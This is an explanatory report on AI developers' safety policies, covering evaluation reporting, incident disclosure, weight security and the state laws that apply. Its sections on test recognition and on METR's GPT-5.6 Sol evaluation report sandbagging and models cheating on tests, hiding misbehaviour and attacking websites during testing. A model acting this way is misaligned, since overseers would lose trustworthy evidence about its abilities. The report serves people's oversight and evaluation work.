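# Publishing evaluation results, reporting incidents and securing model weights in AI developers' safety policies

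## What the three commitments are and why they appear together

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will test them for severe risks and what they will do if the results are worrying. Three promises recur in these policies and in the government documents behind them: to publish the results of safety tests, to report serious failures, and to guard the models against theft. The promises began as voluntary pledges in 2023 and 2024. California has required parts of them by law since January 2026, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed their own laws.

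### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), counted any model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as models improve. California's law instead counts any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A fixed number is easier to check, but it excludes models that reach the same abilities with less computation.

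A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it applies. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the resulting policies.

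Most frameworks rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Anthropic, for instance, ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The results of such tests depend on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts or further training to bring out everything a model can do. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, the results can be reassuring even when the model has dangerous capabilities.

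Developers compare evaluation results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their frameworks call for stronger safeguards or security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold was the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. When Anthropic releases a model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a document called a system card, which some companies call a model card.

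Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Axios described them as the distillate of long and expensive training (*White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, 2023). Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

An incident is a failure of a model or its security that caused, or could have caused, harm. This includes near misses and failures during internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself, often before the public can. California's legal term, "critical safety incident", covers a much narrower class of events.

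### Three rounds of voluntary promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recorded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

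The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations they had run, important limits in the model's performance, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They had to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly. They also promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which meant restricting access to staff whose jobs required it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment.

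None of the eight commitments required a company to report incidents. The closest were promises to work towards sharing information with governments and other companies, including on attempts to get round safeguards, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. None of them made a decision depend on a test result, so a company could find a dangerous capability, report it and still release the model without breaking any commitment.

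The UK government went further in its recommendations three months later. At its request, leading AI companies published their safety policies on 27 October 2023, as it announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, shortly before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine practices that it recommended companies consider but expressly did not require.

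The UK government's document is the only one of the three founding documents that deals directly with all three commitments. It proposed that companies give the full information to government and publish a transparency report that left out anything commercially sensitive, and usually anything that exposed a model's weaknesses or helped dangerous capabilities spread. On security, it wanted cyber, physical and personnel protection from the start of development, because a dangerous model can leak and do harm before anyone releases it. On incidents, it suggested that companies tell the authorities about safety and security failures, including near misses. A report could give the dates, the parties affected, the harm, the models involved and how the company could have avoided the incident. The government said companies should report signs of the most severe risks as soon as possible. It also admitted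 that the authorities that would receive all this information might not exist yet.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The signatories came from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called this geographic spread a world first. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

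The Seoul signatories added the link between tests and decisions that the 2023 list lacked. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They promised robust security controls for unreleased weights. Incident reporting was again missing, apart from a renewed promise to work towards sharing information.

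The security promises in the White House and Seoul commitments apply to "unreleased" weights, meaning those a company intends to keep to itself. A company that deliberately puts its weights online for anyone to download does not break either promise.

### How many companies followed through

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page recorded new signatories in February 2025. METR counted four, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

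METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six signatories had published nothing at that time: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices. So some ten months after the deadline they had accepted, about three in five signatories had published what they promised.

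The three commitments appear very unevenly across the twelve frameworks. METR found provisions on securing model weights in all of them except Naver's. Incident reporting is not among the nine elements that METR identified as common to the policies, although individual companies may have provisions on it. Self-interest is a plausible explanation. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and their theft hurts the developer first, whereas publishing an unfavorable test result or admitting a failure mostly benefits other people. If that is right, incident reporting was the commitment most likely to need a legal requirement.

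The frameworks have changed a good deal since that count. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides. The frameworks also change quickly, so a claim about what a company has promised needs a version number. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and the latest list in METR's *Published company policies* shows version 3.4.

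### The case for the commitments

Developers hold the evidence about their models because they train them, test them before anyone else can, and see how customers use them. The UK government described a large information gap between developers and the people who oversee or use their systems, and said the pace of progress widens it. An official who wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon has to rely on the developer's tests or run new ones with access that the developer grants. Publishing evaluation results narrows the gap, as leaflets do for medicines and labels do for food.

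Most of what a developer can publish before release is evaluation results, which are predictions. Testers set the model tasks under controlled conditions and infer what it could do in the hands of many users, some malicious and some with better tools than the testers had. The inference can be wrong, for example because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability or because the company later connected the model to software that made it more capable. In 2023 the UK government conceded that nobody knew how reliable or predictive the available methods were, and it doubted that any fixed set of tests could catch every risk.

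Incidents show where the predictions, or the safeguards built on them, went wrong. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot give useful help with a certain kind of attack, and a criminal then uses the model to help carry one out. The evaluation was wrong, and the company needs better tests. If the company had instead known about the ability but its filters let the request through, the tests were fine and the filters need improvement. Without an incident report, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

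In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) attacked business and government websites while testers were measuring their ability to hack, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A table of scores from those tests would have shown that the models could hack, but not that the test environment had failed to contain them.

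Collecting incident reports in one place may also reveal patterns across the industry that a company cannot see from its own failures alone. In 2025, advisers to California's governor raised the idea of a public registry of AI incidents. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, compared it to existing systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

Weight theft undermines the other commitments, because any published statement that safeguards make a model safe assumes that nobody has stolen the weights. A developer that releases a model with dangerous abilities usually argues that its safeguards stop people from using those abilities. Many of those safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, checks on accounts and staff who watch for misuse, apply only when the model runs on the developer's own servers. A thief who copies the weights avoids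 them, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove those refusals. The UK government warned in 2023 that people with a leaked or stolen model may simply be able to remove its protections.

The three commitments appear together because they affect one another, even though different teams inside a company carry them out. Evaluation results show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which determines how strong its security needs to be. An incident can reveal that the model crossed the threshold earlier than the tests indicated. If a company publishes candid results but secures its weights poorly, potential thieves can learn what the model they might steal is capable of.

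### "Trust but verify"

The 2023 and 2024 promises left the companies to judge their own compliance. Legislators in California looked for a middle course between that and detailed regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The law that followed, SB 53, is a narrower successor to SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53* that legislators dropped, among other things, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

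*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because AI changes so fast, governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. The approach is to trust companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work.

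Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group seems to have been right about routine checking when it wrote. California has since begun to address this. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of AI auditors. On 18 November he released recommendations, which are not law, for compulsory independent testing and wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues also want stronger assessment capacity in the state and fuller information to government about serious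 incidents.

Some objections apply to the whole arrangement, even if the checking is good. A company can publish selectively, including only flattering test results in its system card. Disclosure can also help attackers or rivals by revealing how testers drew out a dangerous ability or how a company built its model. The usual answer to the worry about attackers is to redact the sensitive parts, but that makes selective publication easier, because outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or something that would embarrass the company. And a candid incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer silence or vague wording.

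### The laws that now apply

The companies that signed at the White House in 2023 meant their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Some states have begun to pass such regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. New York's start date below comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European entries follow Articles 51 and 113 of the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024.

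| Law | Whom it covers | Start date or status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations; further duties if yearly revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, under a framework similar to California's | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models, under a framework similar to California's | In law by 22 October 2026 |
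| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 |

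## What a published evaluation report should contain

To check a developer's judgement about a dangerous capability, an outsider needs the scores and an explanation of what harm the developer was worried about, what exactly it tested, and how it got from the scores to a decision.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found no widely used standard for reporting this information, so they proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM has 28 criteria and covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in which a model works through a set list of questions or tasks. It does not cover trials with human volunteers or open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. The points measure only reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test.

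METR gives a broader list in its note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, dated 27 June 2025 on its *Updates* page. According to the summary in METR's *Featured Research*, the note sets out areas for risk transparency and technical questions that a developer could answer. METR also puts questions to developers directly. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a pilot questionnaire on risk (METR, 2026).

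### The harm, the threshold and the tasks

A report should start by describing the harm the evaluation is meant to assess. Under STREAM, developers name the kind of person who might misuse the model, the means they would use and the model capability that would help them. McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good answer describes a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Laboratory technique is the main obstacle for such a group, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. The same test would reveal much less about the danger from a state programme that already employs virologists. Without this description, readers cannot judge whether the developer ran the right test or which dangers it did not test for.

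Some model cards are meant more as product documentation than as risk assessments. xAI says the main aim of its Grok 4.5 card is to set out the model's strengths and limitations so that people know where it is most useful.

The report has to connect the capability threshold in the developer's safety framework to a test score. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability in question. In their example, a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work, and human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert laboratory skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, so the developer needs to run harder tests. Without this explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 70% is cause for concern. Developers should also say whether they chose the cut-off before they saw the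 results, because they may have adjusted a later one to fit them.

The report should state the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and how the developer graded the answers, so that readers can judge how hard the tasks were. If another AI model did the grading, the developer should name it and say whether human experts checked its marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously.

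*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how much the answer format matters. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting problems, asking it to pick one correct answer to each. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI did disclose the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, but readers had no warning that the choice could matter this much.

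A sample question can also show readers what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple facts or reasoning and planning. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen and still show what kind of question it asked.

### The model version and its safeguards

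Developers often test a model before they have finished training it, and an early version may be less capable than the one they release. If the report does not identify which version was tested, readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the released model. xAI states in its Grok 4.6 card that the results come from the final version it deployed, unless it states otherwise. When a developer has tested only an earlier version, STREAM calls for an estimate of how much that version and the released one differ in ability.

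A model may score low because it cannot do a task or because it refuses to, and readers cannot tell which if the report omits whether safeguards were on. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary user would get, while tests with safeguards off come closer to what someone could get by stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. It is best to report both results, along with the number of questions the model refused.

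Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards did better. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may also make it less capable. Testing only the version without safeguards can therefore also underestimate what the model can do.

### Elicitation

A model limited to one attempt, a short answer and no tools may fail a question it could solve with web search and several tries. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which single improvements, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work in several steps, had a similar effect. Moderately skilled attackers could use many of these methods, so testers who leave them out can underestimate the danger.

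Developers can disclose the prompts, tools and scaffolding, the number of attempts, the limits on time and answer length, and any extra training they did for the test. They can also report how much staff time they spent looking for better methods. Showing results under several conditions helps too. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score rises from 47.3% under standard conditions to 63.7% with better scaffolding, more resources and the best of five attempts. If a score is still rising with more testing effort, readers should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

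Attackers also keep improving their methods after a model's release. STREAM therefore includes a forecast of how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the forecast should also cover the next one to two years.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (cited in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*).

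If a model recognises that its hacking skill is being tested, the result is still valid unless the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of whether a model behaves well, recognition is a problem even without sandbagging, because good behaviour during a test the model recognises is weak evidence that it will behave well when it doesn't think it is being tested.

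Testers sometimes count how often a model says it seems to be in a test, but this count can miss many cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on this measure, but that other analysis suggested it could often recognise tests without saying so. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

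A developer can report how it looked for signs, stated or unstated, that the model recognized it was being tested, and how often it found them. It can also make the test more realistic, or suppress the recognition inside the model, and report whether the results change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests and on recognition that the model does not put into words.

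A clean result can be hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment, cheat and try to hide misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers can help readers interpret such results by saying whether they trained the model on its written reasoning, since that training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR gave OpenAI credit for deciding not to do this.

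### Human and earlier-model baselines

A score of 60% means little unless readers know how well people do on the same test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models and showed that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison with experts is far more useful for judging the possible danger, although the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

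A report should describe its human baseline by giving the number of people, their qualifications, the time they had, the tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try hard. Tired or unmotivated experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes fewer resources than comparing it with a human baseline, but it risks what McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". Each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even though capability rises a lot across the series. Using the same human baseline for every model shows that total rise.

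### The result and its uncertainty

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.741

*p* ≈ 0.259

A result of "0 out of 10" is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds about 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in one test out of twenty, and someone who gave it five tries would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. Thirty straight failures lower the upper limit on the plausible success rate from about 26% to about 10%, and a hundred lower it to about 3%. Testers would need 299 straight failures to get it below 1%.

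The calculation gives a one-sided limit, which puts all of the allowed 5% error at the upper end. The usual two-sided interval would reach about 31%, so a report should name the method. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Ten tries at one question may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide less evidence than ten separate tasks would. The limit also accounts only for random variation. If the testers withheld a tool that the model needed, even a thousand failures would not show what it could do with the tool.

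STREAM includes a measure of uncertainty in its minimum. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels for sharing internal test results and includes confidence intervals and sample sizes only from the middle level up. STREAM's position seems better for a published report, because readers need these figures to tell a real difference from noise.

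Sometimes the main uncertainty comes from a decision about scoring. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was a 50% time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

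The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it submitted work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
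|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Estimate far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each scoring rule depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting every stolen answer as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting stolen answers as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval became so wide.

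A company could use the same test runs to publish only the first figure and present its model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, the comparison Transformer draws, or to publish only the last and claim that the model handles nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different results.

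A single estimate with a range is enough when the scoring rule makes little difference. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.

### From the result to the decision

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. If METR had printed "11.3 hours" next to its conclusion without this explanation, readers would have assumed that the figure supported it.

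Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a model's benchmark score, from normative ones, such as that the model is safe enough to release. They argue that developers usually give the least evidence for the claims that matter most. Developers typically report that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons above a threshold, but almost never explain the testers' methods or the choice of threshold. This is the researchers' general assessment rather than a count of reports. They propose that papers at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, list every safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the remaining uncertainty. A company could include the same list in a system card.

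STREAM also recommends reporting what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. A company might state in advance that it would assign a higher risk level if the model met any three of five conditions, such as beating human experts on two benchmarks. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether any result would have led to a different decision. Under STREAM, the report should also describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant and how long staff had to consider them before release, because for some past releases staff had only hours or days.

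### How real reports compare

Reed and colleagues scored the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote them. Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report, but the documentation of any single test met fewer. The best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting on o3 ranged from 8 of 22 for one test to 11 of 20 for another. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

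Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. They also thought reports were becoming more detailed. The scores therefore don't describe the system cards of 2026, but they are a starting point for judging them.

Two summary passages that Anthropic published in 2026 show how much quality can vary even within one company. The stronger is in the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The weaker is the argument about alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions) in the 24 July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

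| Item | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Cyberattacks; catastrophic harm from misalignment | Harm from misalignment |
| Tasks | Names four cyber tests, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz | Refers to overall capability |
| Baseline | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
| Result | At least equal to Mythos 5; Mythos 5.1 well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests | No more capable overall than Fable 5; no new concerning alignment properties |
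| Reasoning | Alignment risk goes from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber evaluations | Fable 5 had a "very low" rating, and Opus 5 adds little to the risk |

A reader of either card has to go to the detailed chapters for the exact model version, the safeguards, the elicitation and the uncertainty. The September passage is still easier to check, because it names the tests and explains why the risk rating changed.

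The July argument is partly reasonable, because a new model that can do no more than one already on the market probably adds little danger. But a model can be no better overall and still have improved at one dangerous task, and the argument works only if Anthropic had rated Fable 5 correctly. By September the company no longer considered alignment risk "very low". Anthropic could have strengthened the July passage by naming the tests it used to compare the two models and saying what would have led it to revise the earlier rating.

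## When to publish, what to hold back and who checks the results

A company can publish its test results before its own staff start using a model, on the day the model is released to the public, weeks later, or at fixed intervals regardless of releases. The timing affects which models outsiders learn about and whether they learn in time to respond. The company must also decide what to leave out of the public version and who may see the rest.

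### Before, at or after release

Developers publish most evaluation results when they release a model publicly, as Anthropic does with its system cards. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, says the company has published one with each major launch. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Customers can then read about a model's dangers on the day they start using it, but the developer's staff have often been using it already. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Some models may never be released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned about during an investigation at Anthropic. Their training runs ended in July, August to September,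 and September to October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were working at around 12 times their normal productivity on average. If Anthropic never releases these models, it will never have to publish system cards for them. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before then.

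Publishing the assessment before internal use would close this gap. It would also reveal to rivals and thieves that a strong new model exists, and the assessment would describe a model that the company may still be changing. A developer can avoid much of these problems by finishing the assessment before staff get the model, sharing it with a reviewer or a government office straight away, and publishing it later.

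Publishing after release has the worst reputation, mostly because of releases in 2025. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published the model card in August. Google's and OpenAI's explanations depended on how they defined "experimental" and "frontier", so a commitment to publish "at release" should specify whether a public preview counts as a release and which models are covered.

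Practice has improved since then. Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month the model launched, and xAI has issued cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. California law also now requires publication by the time of deployment.

One advantage of publishing later is that more evidence is available. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can no longer use these tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A system card written for launch day can't include evidence from such long studies, so developers need a later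 occasion to publish it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and withdrew its pledge to pause development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new policy, and a second is dated August.

A system card mainly describes one model. A Risk Report covers all the company's models, including those that only its staff use, and sets their abilities beside the safeguards and security around them. The February report rated the risk of catastrophe in four areas:

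- Sabotage by a model working inside a powerful organisation: very low but not negligible.
- Automated research and development that moves too fast for society to manage: very low.
- Chemical and biological weapons of known kinds: very low but not negligible.
- New kinds of chemical and biological weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty.

For each area, Anthropic planned to discuss both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company can always make the first risk look small by pointing to a careless rival, so the second is harder to discuss comfortably.

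Reports published on a fixed schedule can also be out of date when they appear. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, and he thought a month had become a long lag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does cover an unreleased system called Model 2, and it describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment. METR published its review of one chapter on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. A company moving this fast needs a second trigger for new reports, such as staff starting to use a model clearly stronger than any in the last report.

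### What to leave out

Some details would help a reader cause harm, such as the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the steps of a laboratory method, and a description of how the company guards its weights. A public report can leave these out and still say that the testers found a way past the safeguards, how long it took them and whether the company has fixed the weakness.

Other details would only embarrass the company, such as a failed test, a badly run survey or an argument among staff about what a result meant. METR found a small example in the February Risk Report. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used its model and counted one missing response as a "no" when summarising the answers. Publishing that detail wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it helps readers judge how carefully the company handled its evidence. A good commitment explicitly rules out redacting information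 to avoid embarrassment.

Commercial secrets are hard to handle because they can be the evidence outsiders need. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, outsiders need figures on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, all of which would be valuable to a rival. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) cut commercially sensitive text only where no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it, and also cut text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it gave a looser list of possible reasons for redaction (legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) and said it would aim to minimise redactions. The older wording is a better model for a commitment because it requires the company to weigh the public's interest before withholding a trade secret.

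Companies usually keep two versions of a report, a full one and a public one with cuts. In 2025 Anthropic gave all the text it had cut from its public pilot report to METR, its internal reviewers and its wider technical staff, and asked METR and the internal reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2025) judged them justified on balance. This arrangement works only if readers can see where text has been removed. The contents page of the February 2026 report, for example, lists one appendix as redacted. It also helps if the company gives the reason for each cut and the reviewer says whether the conclusion depends on the missing text.

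A much larger set of redactions in November 2026 tested this method. METR had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and sent the company a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to passages from METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and did. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the redactions left the public version without most of the reasoning behind METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own AI. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

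Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting any report, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full text. That seems right for this kind of evidence, because a legislature or regulator can read trade secrets without passing them to competitors and, unlike METR, can act on what it finds.

Sharing information with more reviewers gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Developers can reasonably ask how a reviewer will protect the information it receives, but the solution should be to improve the reviewer's security rather than to share less with it.

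### Three ways to check

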